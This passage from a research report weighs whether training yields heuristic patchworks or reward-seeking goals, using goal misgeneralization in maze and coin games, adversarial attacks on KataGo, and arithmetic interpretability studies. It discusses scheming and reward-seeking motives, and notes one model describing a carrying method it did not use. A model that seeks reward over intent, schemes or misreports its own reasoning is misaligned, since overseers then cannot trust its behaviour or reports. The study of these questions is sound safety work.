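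Turner replied that the mixture Wentworth described was roughly what he had meant by computations active in particular situations. Their positions were indeed much closer than they had seemed, because Wentworth's restated argument concerns abilities more than goals. A routine that accepts any goal is the repurposable engine that Carlsmith describes in people, and a patchwork can use it as easily as a signal-seeker can. Wentworth can get from one routine to one goal only if compression also acts on the goals, and there a single objective has to compete with Pope's generator.

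### Counting the bits

An example with invented numbers shows what that competition depends on. Suppose that training covers N kinds of situation, each of which requires different behaviour. A patchwork needs 40 bits for each heuristic, including its gate. A signal-seeker needs 5,000 bits for its goal and planner, plus 30 bits per situation to record what scores there. The two description lengths are

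patchwork = 40N

signal-seeker = 5,000 + 30N.

They are equal when 10N = 5,000, so the patchwork is shorter below 500 situations and the signal-seeker is shorter above.

If pretraining has already built the planner, reinforcement learning has to add only the goal, which takes 200 bits, and the signal-seeker becomes the shorter of the two from 20 situations upwards. Alternatively, the signal-seeker could stay as it was while the patchwork gets a generator like Pope's. The generator takes 2,000 bits, but each situation then needs only 31 bits because the heuristics share most of their machinery. The patchwork's length is then 2,000 + 31N, which is less than the signal-seeker's 5,000 + 30N until N reaches 3,000.

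| Situations (N) | Patchwork, separate heuristics | Patchwork, shared generator | Signal-seeker, planner not yet built | Signal-seeker, planner already built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 5,100 | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 33,000 | 35,000 | 30,200 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 312,000 | 305,000 | 300,200 |

Which policy is shorter depends on what the network has already built and how much its parts share. A comparison can easily go wrong by crediting only one policy with an advantage that both would have. For example, a planner that pretraining supplies for the signal-seeker is also available to the patchwork. If that planner shortened the generator to 100 bits, the break-even point against the 200-bit goal would be 100 situations instead of 20.

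When N is large, the number of bits needed per situation matters more than the fixed number. The example assumes that a heuristic takes more bits than a record of what scores well. If each heuristic took only 25 bits, the signal-seeker would always need more bits than the patchwork. But if the signal-seeker could read what scores well from the task itself, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, it might need to store almost nothing for each situation. Its total would then stay near 5,000 bits, which is less than the original patchwork's 40N when there are more than about 125 situations. Clear grading criteria in a task's instructions could therefore reduce the number of bits needed to represent signal-seeking.

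N may also be much smaller than the number of training tasks. *The behavioral selection model* notes that developers might use only a few kinds of reward function, such as one fixed reward model and a set of test cases. One motive for each kind would then be enough to earn the maximum reward. With N at five or ten, even separate heuristics are shorter than a signal-seeker that uses a planner already built in pretraining.

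### Whether gradient descent favours short programs

The number of bits needed to specify a policy matters only if training tends to find policies that need few, and some participants doubted that it does. One argued that training favours flat regions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. He thought such a region might contain many different bundles of heuristics that all score about the same, and need not contain a simple program.

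Vendrov thought that networks generalise because of weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay favours networks with a small sum of squared parameters, which is not the same as a short description. For example, a network can pass on a signal through one connection of strength 1 or through two connections of strength 0.5 each. The output is the same, but the sum of squares is 1 for the single connection and 0.5 for the pair. Weight decay therefore favours the pair, even though two connections take longer to describe than one.

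He also said that if compact policies were so common, he would expect engineers to be able to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. In practice, he said, performance fell dramatically after about a twofold reduction. Another participant answered that a factor of two was already a great deal, because if the parameters can move in half of all possible directions without affecting the loss, the region of good settings is enormous. Most of those directions may involve many parameters changing together, so engineers can't necessarily find individual parameters to delete.

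The same participant described unpublished mathematical work that gave some reason to think small parameters and simplicity might go together after all. It related the breadth of a flat region to the number and size of the independent features that a network computes. A feature is something the network works out from its input, such as whether a sentence is a question. Fewer and smaller features give a broader region. The number and size of features measure complexity, though perhaps not in the same way as program length. This measure would count against a patchwork whose heuristics each need their own features, but much less against one whose heuristics use the same features in different ways. Vendrov said he would change his view if small parameters and short descriptions turned out to be roughly equivalent. The 2022 exchange rested mostly on theory, but later experiments on small networks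 and narrowly fine-tuned models have measured some of the quantities involved.

### Motives that score equally well

In January 2026 Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argued that several kinds of motive can lead to nearly the best possible training score. One is wanting to do well in training, or wanting something closely tied to doing well, such as reward. Another is scheming. A third is what he calls an optimal kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour on the training tasks. Because a model that seeks reward or a high score and a well-fitted patchwork can be equally successful, which one training produces depends on other influences that Mallen calls "implicit priors".

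*The behavioral selection model*, an earlier essay by Mallen, suggests that compactness might favour a general goal and that speed might favour a patchwork of heuristics. Habits acquired in pretraining also still affect current models substantially after reinforcement learning, so training may stop well short of the best-scoring motives of any kind.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, argues that after training, a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as opportunities arose, whereas a kludge fitted to the training tasks would be unlikely to pursue a highly unfamiliar strategy competently. It also acknowledges that the earlier essay left out a model's reflection on its own motives, which might be the most important influence.

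Mallen's January analysis gives another reason to expect a single goal, one that doesn't depend on program length. Training reinforces a way of thinking in more situations if it applies in more situations, just as the pressures from many rare failures add up in favor of one change that fixes them all. If training consists of 1,000 equally common kinds of task, a disposition to work out what the grader wants could grow 100 times as fast as a heuristic for one of them, even if each success strengthened it only a tenth as much.

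That calculation assumes that strength gained on one task carries over fully to the others and that the disposition keeps contributing to success. Once a heuristic earns the maximum reward in its own situation, thinking about the grader cannot improve the result. Most of the pressure should therefore come from unfamiliar tasks, where the model has no suitable heuristic but can work out what would score well. *The behavioral selection model* gives this as a key reason to doubt that training produces highly piecemeal motives. It compares such motives with memorised text. Training a language model on a passage makes it more likely to repeat those exact words, but also strengthens general patterns that help to predict them, and other passages update those patterns further.

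*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. It divides an AI model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skill. Each approach improves faster the more often the AI model uses it, and some of the improvement transfers to similar tasks. In the simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it started out very rare, as long as training included enough different environments. The rarer it was at first, the more environments it needed, and this relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

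The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. If a patchwork performs just as well from the start, the first assumption fails, although reward-seeking might still win if it improved faster. The essay also assumes that practice with one approach doesn't help the other, which it calls probably unrealistic, and it presents the model as untested. One commenter objected that the equations include no cost for learning a skill. If a reward-seeker needs the local skills anyway, training might do better to improve those instead of adding reasoning about reward. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well without being about reward. Frequent reinforcement favours general abilities of every kind, not just a reward-seeking goal.

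Mallen uses a related argument against scheming. A schemer has to remember that a good score is only a means to another goal. If it never needs to act on that distinction during training, it may lose the distinction and become an ordinary signal-seeker. Similarly, a signal-seeker whose cached habits always score well would never need to check the grader and override a habit, so it might lose the ability to do so and become a patchwork. Whether it keeps the ability would depend on how often training includes tasks on which the habits fail.

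## Game-playing networks: a maze, a coin and rare Go positions

In a small computer game, researchers can control how often a habit fails during training, then watch what the trained agent does when the habit no longer earns reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using games from Procgen, which generates many different levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. In several games, they made whatever earned the reward always appear together with something else during training, such as a particular corner of the screen, and then separated the two.

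The agents saw only the screen, which did not show the reward, so they had little chance of learning to seek reward itself. The single goal they could have learned was to reach the rewarded object, as Carlsmith's training saint would. The games therefore compare a patchwork of heuristics with that goal, not with the goal of seeking the reward signal.

### The maze network

In one game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the attempt. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on this game. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the network trained with the 5×5 region, which had 3.5 million parameters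 and had trained on 100,000 mazes. Turner, who supervised the study, later cited it as evidence of several situational drives. According to a plot by monte m, a member of the team, the mouse found the cheese every time it was in the 5×5 region.

The team kept 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the top-right region where it had been during training, and in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others, it passed the turning to the cheese and carried on towards the top right.

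Three distances helped predict the network's choice: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A statistical model that used all three was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model removed a little over a third of the errors.

The effect of straight-line distance is the hardest to explain as reward-seeking. An agent that prefers to get its reward sooner should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. But when two pieces of cheese were the same number of steps away, the mouse was more likely to go for the one that was closer in a straight line. An earlier online write-up of the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, found that the strongest influence was the distance between the cheese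 and the corner where the mouse had been rewarded for reaching it in training. Cheese nearer that corner had more effect on the mouse's route.

The team then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. They moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels whose high values followed it. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry a little else.

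Setting just one of the 256 values in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top right.

Mini and colleagues measured an edit's strength by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target (multiplying the probabilities and taking the root). Averaged over all the squares in 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 for an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These are per-step figures, so if every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a pause or wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team had not found.

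### One drive or several

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had multiple goals that depended on context. Their best evidence that its parts are separable is a second kind of edit. They recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there. When the team made both changes at once, both effects appeared without interfering with each other.

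However, the edits worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more drawn to cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. If each vector set the strength of a drive, both directions should have worked. The cheese vector more plausibly changes what the network registers as being in the maze. A second signal that the cheese is there would add nothing if the network already detects it. The vector also transferred from one maze to another when the cheese was in the same place, which fits this explanation. One reader similarly suggested that channel 55 might just record where the cheese is and play no part in any motive to reach it. An agent with a single goal would also change course if somebody edited its record of where things were.

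The behaviour might even come from a single odd preference. In the simplest version, the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value, discounted by the number of steps needed to reach them. The effect of straight-line distance counts against this version, but a more complicated formula, in which cheese is worth more the closer it is to the corner, could fit better. "Cheese plus corner" is also too simple a description of a patchwork. The researchers had assumed it early on, but their online write-up corrected this because in some mazes the mouse went to neither place.

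The network clearly did not have the single goal of reaching cheese. It is more natural to describe its behavior as the result of several influences, each stronger in situations that resemble past rewarded ones, and shard theory had led the team to look for the straight-line effect in advance. But the experiment doesn't show how many influences there are, or that they took less capacity to represent than a single cheese-seeking goal would have. The network had enough capacity for either, since another network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

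### The prediction about DreamerV3

One critic thought the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents and expected a stronger algorithm trained on the same mazes to look much more like a plain maximiser of reward. The critic proposed DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. The original mouse had reached the cheese in 69% of mazes in an earlier sample. The critic offered an even bet that a medium or large version of DreamerV3 would reach it in more than 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. A member of the team replied that a result above 90% would be somewhat surprising and one above 99% very surprising.

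Nobody in the exchange reported running the test, and it seems nobody has run it. Even a score of 99% would show that the agent sought cheese but not that it sought reward, because the cheese and the reward would still have coincided.

The critic also predicted that a slight change to the training mazes, such as sometimes placing the cheese in the bottom-right corner too, would remove the odd behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had already tried something close to this by enlarging the region where the cheese appeared in training. As the region grew, the mice did better in mazes with cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The critic guessed that the mouse trained with a 15×15 region would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time, and the team member agreed that this matched the earlier results. Even so, a few recordings showed that mouse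 leaving the cheese behind. A 15×15 region also covers the whole of many mazes, so hardly any cheese positions were unfamiliar to this mouse.

### The coin

The coin game gives a clearer idea of how much variety is enough. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, against a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the hazards competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

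A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. An agent trained in the same way picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the successes were accidental, because the coin lay in the agent's path.

In training, an agent that had learned to run to the right would have behaved the same as one that had learned to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by building levels in which the player could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. The training method also produces a critic, a component that learns to estimate how much reward is coming. Its estimate was highest when the player was touching the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. Two components trained together on the same reward had therefore learned different proxies for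 it, the rightward direction and the wall, instead of the coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for a moved coin, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of moved coins, as in the 2023 follow-up, it would lose 41% of the reward on 2% of levels, or about 0.8% of the reward overall. That loss was enough for training to change the habit. When the coin never moved, running right lost no reward, so training did not change it.

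Training did not have to include every coin position. When DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to learn to pursue coins anywhere. Switching from running right to following the coin improved the result for every coin position at once, so many rare failures together favored the same correction.

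In another game, an agent kept a habit from training after it stopped being useful. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

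They suggest that agents learn such stand-ins because the stand-ins are easier to detect than the real source of reward, or come up more often. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a substitute. This supports the idea that a patchwork can match or beat a single goal in training, although in that work the designers chose the substitutes and the agents did not develop their own.

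Developers can also give rare levels more weight in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods in which a second process selects training levels with high regret, meaning a large difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the process selects those mazes more often. In a rebuilt version of the cheese task, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the available mazes had it away from the corner, and some still worked at lower shares. Random sampling failed at some of the shares where regret-based selection succeeded.

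In the formula for the average gap, p(c) is the share of training spent on situation c. Ordinary training leaves p(c) as the designer set it. Regret-based selection increases p(c) wherever the loss is large, so a failure that was too rare to matter becomes a large part of training.

### Rare positions in Go

An opponent can do the same thing to a finished system. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human champion. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

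Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network with search switched off, by tricking it into passing too early under the scoring rules in use. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. But a new attacker, trained against the corrected version, found a more serious weakness. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an ordinary KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move.

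In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, which leaves KataGo's own stones in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and it often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses the whole ring. The attacker otherwise plays very weakly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to expect to beat anybody.

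Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found the weakness. As an invented example, suppose a ring of this kind arises in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo always loses when it does. Removing the weakness would then improve its results in ordinary play by 0.01 percentage points, so training would push only very weakly toward fixing it. The attacker produces the ring in nearly every game, which changes p(c) but not the network.

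KataGo is an awkward example of a patchwork, though. It chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, and its training rewarded winning, so its design is much closer to a signal-seeker than to a set of separate drives. It failed because it misjudged which positions win, and it makes those judgments using patterns the network learned from common positions. Patchworks may well fail in edge cases, but a signal-seeker that relies on learned judgments about what will score well can have the same kind of blind spot. More explicit reasoning helped somewhat. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, the attacker's share of wins fell to 72% in a sample of 50 games. At that setting, a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

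### How well retraining worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This was enough to protect KataGo from the original attacker, which soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it recovered much of its success with a slightly different ring.

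Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own training on practice positions, which had by then grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. In the second, they alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest attacker. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

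| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
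| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move but only 27% at 65,536. It also reports that the new attack on the nine-round version almost stopped working once KataGo searched more. But training an attacker usually took much less computation than training the program it beat. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much as its opponent. The gift attack also exposed a new kind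 of weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

Most of the reliable attacks were still variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. Human players find them all about equally easy to handle, but learning to handle earlier versions did not reliably protect KataGo against the next. The coin agent, by contrast, learned from a few unusual levels to follow coins anywhere. In both games, one general change would have fixed a whole family of rare failures. Amateur Go players easily learn the one needed in Go, but training produced such a change only in the coin game. Training on many rare cases is therefore not always enough to replace a collection of local rules with a general one.

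Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, since defending against each known attack takes relatively little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

Rare situations can also become common without a hostile opponent. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained affects which answers its grader has to score. If the grader wrongly gives full marks to one unusual kind of answer, and the model happens to produce such an answer once, training makes the model more likely to do so again. An error that would be very rare on ordinary answers can then affect a large share of the answers the grader scores.

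## Language models: heuristics for common cases and the long tail of rare ones

A language model learning to predict text has no influence over its training examples. People have already written the text, and the model only assigns a probability to each possible next word. Even a model whose sole goal was low loss could achieve it only by predicting well, so on ordinary text it should give nearly the same probabilities as a model that just applies predictive heuristics.

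The loss pushes both models towards the same numbers. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the next word is "the" 70% of the time. If a model gives "the" a probability of p, and all other words count as one alternative, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.611, when p is 0.7. It rises to 0.632 if p is 0.6 and to 0.765 if p is 0.9, so a model gains nothing by hedging or exaggerating. A loss-seeker that understood this would answer 70%. A heuristic that training has corrected thousands of times would also settle near 70%, without representing the loss.

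A model can't predict what comes next just by wanting low loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a conversation between two physicists, which nobody could predict without knowing some physics, and the text "2534 + 7261 =", which requires arithmetic. A loss-seeker that couldn't add would get the sum wrong however much it wanted low loss. A patchwork of heuristics and a loss-seeker both need this knowledge, but the loss-seeker also has to represent its goal and the scoring rule. For a predictor, representing the goal uses extra capacity without any benefit unless it improves some of the predictions.

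### Where a loss-seeker would predict differently

A model could improve some predictions by reasoning about its training data. Suppose developers want to test a model on a particular exam, so they remove from the training data every web page that quotes a complete question. During training, the model is given a page that has quoted most of a question. Predictive heuristics would complete the question in the natural way. A loss-seeker that had read about the deletions could infer that the quotation must break off or change, or the page would have been deleted.

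That advantage lasts only while the case is unusual. If the developers also delete the millions of pages that contain certain swear words, a model will learn not to predict those words even if it has no information about the deletion.

A change in the scoring rule could also distinguish the two models. Suppose the score for a few documents is the probability the model gave to the correct word. In the earlier example, answering 70% would then earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while answering 100% would earn 0.7. A loss-seeker that knew about the change would answer 100%, while the heuristic would still answer 70%.

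The difference would be larger if the model could affect the text it had to predict. If it wrote a paragraph and was then scored on predicting it, a loss-seeker could repeat one word throughout to make the paragraph very easy to predict. Ordinary pretraining never offers this opportunity, so it does not directly strengthen or weaken a tendency to take it.

Prediction is thus a favourable case for the claim that a patchwork of heuristics can match a signal-seeker, but mainly because seeking low loss as a goal adds so little on this task. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions determine its score, and it has many more chances to raise that score by thinking about the grader.

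### Three heuristics and a model's word probabilities

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely a few simple rules reproduce the probabilities that language models give. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training, from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but the team also trained models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which update a running memory as they read text.

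The team tested the models on words in sentences from the web, leaving out any that appeared in the training data. They then tried to predict the logarithm of each word's probability from three quantities:

- the word's frequency in a large body of text;
- its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the four words before it (or fewer words, if that sequence never occurs);
- its similarity in meaning to the earlier words in the sentence.

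For each checkpoint, they fitted a weighted sum of the three to the model's log-probabilities. Early in training, when frequency had its strongest effect, this sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply before levelling off in the smaller models. After the first steps of training, the sum always explained at least 50% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.71), even in the largest models.

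The models relied first on the frequency of single words, then increasingly on longer sequences. Larger models moved further away from word frequency than smaller ones. They also began to do better on standard tests of ability in the last phase, while the three heuristics were fitting them less well. Much of what makes them useful therefore probably lies outside these heuristics.

A close fit does not show that a model works by these rules, because the regularities are in the text. A loss-seeker with perfect knowledge of English would also expect "America" after "the United States of". Networks with quite different architectures can also give very similar probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text, each from six random starting points, and from the 80th step onwards the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93.

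The models' errors are more informative. Even late in training, they gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram counts alone would suggest. This could be sensible, since most five-word sequences are too rare to give reliable counts, and a careful forecaster would also consider how common each word is overall. But Michaelov and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models kept predicting familiar sequences and related words where the context made them wrong. A model that sought low loss and could use the context would avoid these mistakes, so they are better evidence of local rules than the bias toward common words.

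### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic is convenient for studying a model's internals because a short general procedure exists and researchers can check whether the model uses it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 300.

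To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on a problem whose answer was 158, but replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component was important. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operation to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to its layer's output, in proportion to how active the input makes it. When the researchers repeated the swaps one neuron at a time, about 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

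Many of the important neurons follow a simple rule. One activates on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the answer is a multiple of 8, when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the two operands are equal. In subtraction, the neurons that respond to equal operands raise the score of zero. The team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule, but they drew up the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

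None of these rules can solve the problem alone, but their effects add up. In a simplified example, suppose one neuron adds 2 points to every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number that ends in 8, and a third adds 2 to every number with 5 as its tens digit. Only 158 gets all three boosts, so it scores 6, and no other number scores more than 4. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which makes 158 about 7.4 times as likely as the next most likely numbers, and more rules of this kind would widen the gap.

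Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by silencing neurons. When they silenced all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Silencing neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

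The models differed greatly in how often they were right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate how well the two older models can divide, because the test ignored remainders and about half of the problems had an answer of zero.

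On average, more of the smaller Llama model's heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support, sometimes because a neuron failed to respond to a problem that fitted its rule. In this report's terms, either a gate failed or the response behind it was too weak.

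The collection of rules also grew gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. On average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint came from neurons that still implemented the same rules at the end of training. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different mechanism.

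The schoolbook method of subtraction takes only a few lines to write down, yet training produced thousands of specialised neurons. This counts against the view that training reliably finds the most compact solution. But a model that answers immediately has to compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, and these models received 226 as a single symbol instead of three digits. So the schoolbook method may have been hard for them to use, as Vendrov's argument about limited computation would suggest.

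### Whether the rules add up to a procedure

Later work disputes the claim that models have no algorithm for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a later Llama model all represent numbers on a kind of helix. Each number has a position on a line and a position on each of several dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model in effect turns each dial by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the ten-step dial moves 6 steps and then 9, ending at 5, while the hundred-step dial ends at 95.

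They tested this by giving GPT-J the wrong first number, then inserting a representation of the right one. The model's own representation raised the score of the correct sum by 8.34 points, and one calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the figures were 7.86 and 5.16.

The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to one position on the ten-step dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used the helix to model the inputs to individual neurons. If thousands of neurons depend on the same few dials, they take fewer bits to specify than thousands of independent rules would, and whether they count as a patchwork or a procedure depends partly on how they are described.

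In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found a mixture of rules in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the 1.

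The lookup feature also worked outside written-out sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The relevant starting year was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995, so the answer was again a sum ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A heuristic's gate can therefore respond to an abstract property shared by different kinds of text, which lets one heuristic cover many situations.

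Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this more systematically in three Llama 3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They wrote the same problems as symbols, stories and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three forms. The largest model still got 97% of multiplications right in code but only 75% in symbols and 65% in stories. When it had solved a problem in one form and failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication.

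They concluded that the failures came mostly from different activity in the same neurons, not from different mechanisms. However, the activity was copied from a successful attempt, in which the model had already computed the answer, so it may have just carried that answer over. The test shows that the model uses the same neurons to produce the answer in all three forms, but not that it was close to solving the problem in the form where it failed.

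These studies show that training can build a capable system out of many small parts that each respond to particular features, but they don't show whether training builds motives in the same way, because a heuristic for computing an answer is not a motive. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps a model subtract, whatever the model's reason for subtracting. A loss-seeking model would also have to calculate 226 − 68, and could use exactly the same neurons.

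### How much the rare cases add up to

The arithmetic studies suggest that models may do worse on less common cases. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, but only 23% when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300. The two teams may have worded their problems differently, but small sums presumably also appear more often in text. How much such weaknesses matter depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common situations to the rarer ones.

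Michaud and colleagues proposed a model of this, which they call the quantization model. It divides what a network can learn into separate skills and facts, called quanta, and assumes that the network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful much more often than others, and a network learns the commonest first. If s determines how quickly they become rarer, the share of cases that need the k-th commonest quantum is

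p(k) = k^(−s) / ζ(s),

where ζ(s) is the sum of k^(−s) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. A network that has learned the first n quanta misses everything after them, which comes to approximately

missed share ≈ n^(1−s) / [(s − 1) × ζ(s)].

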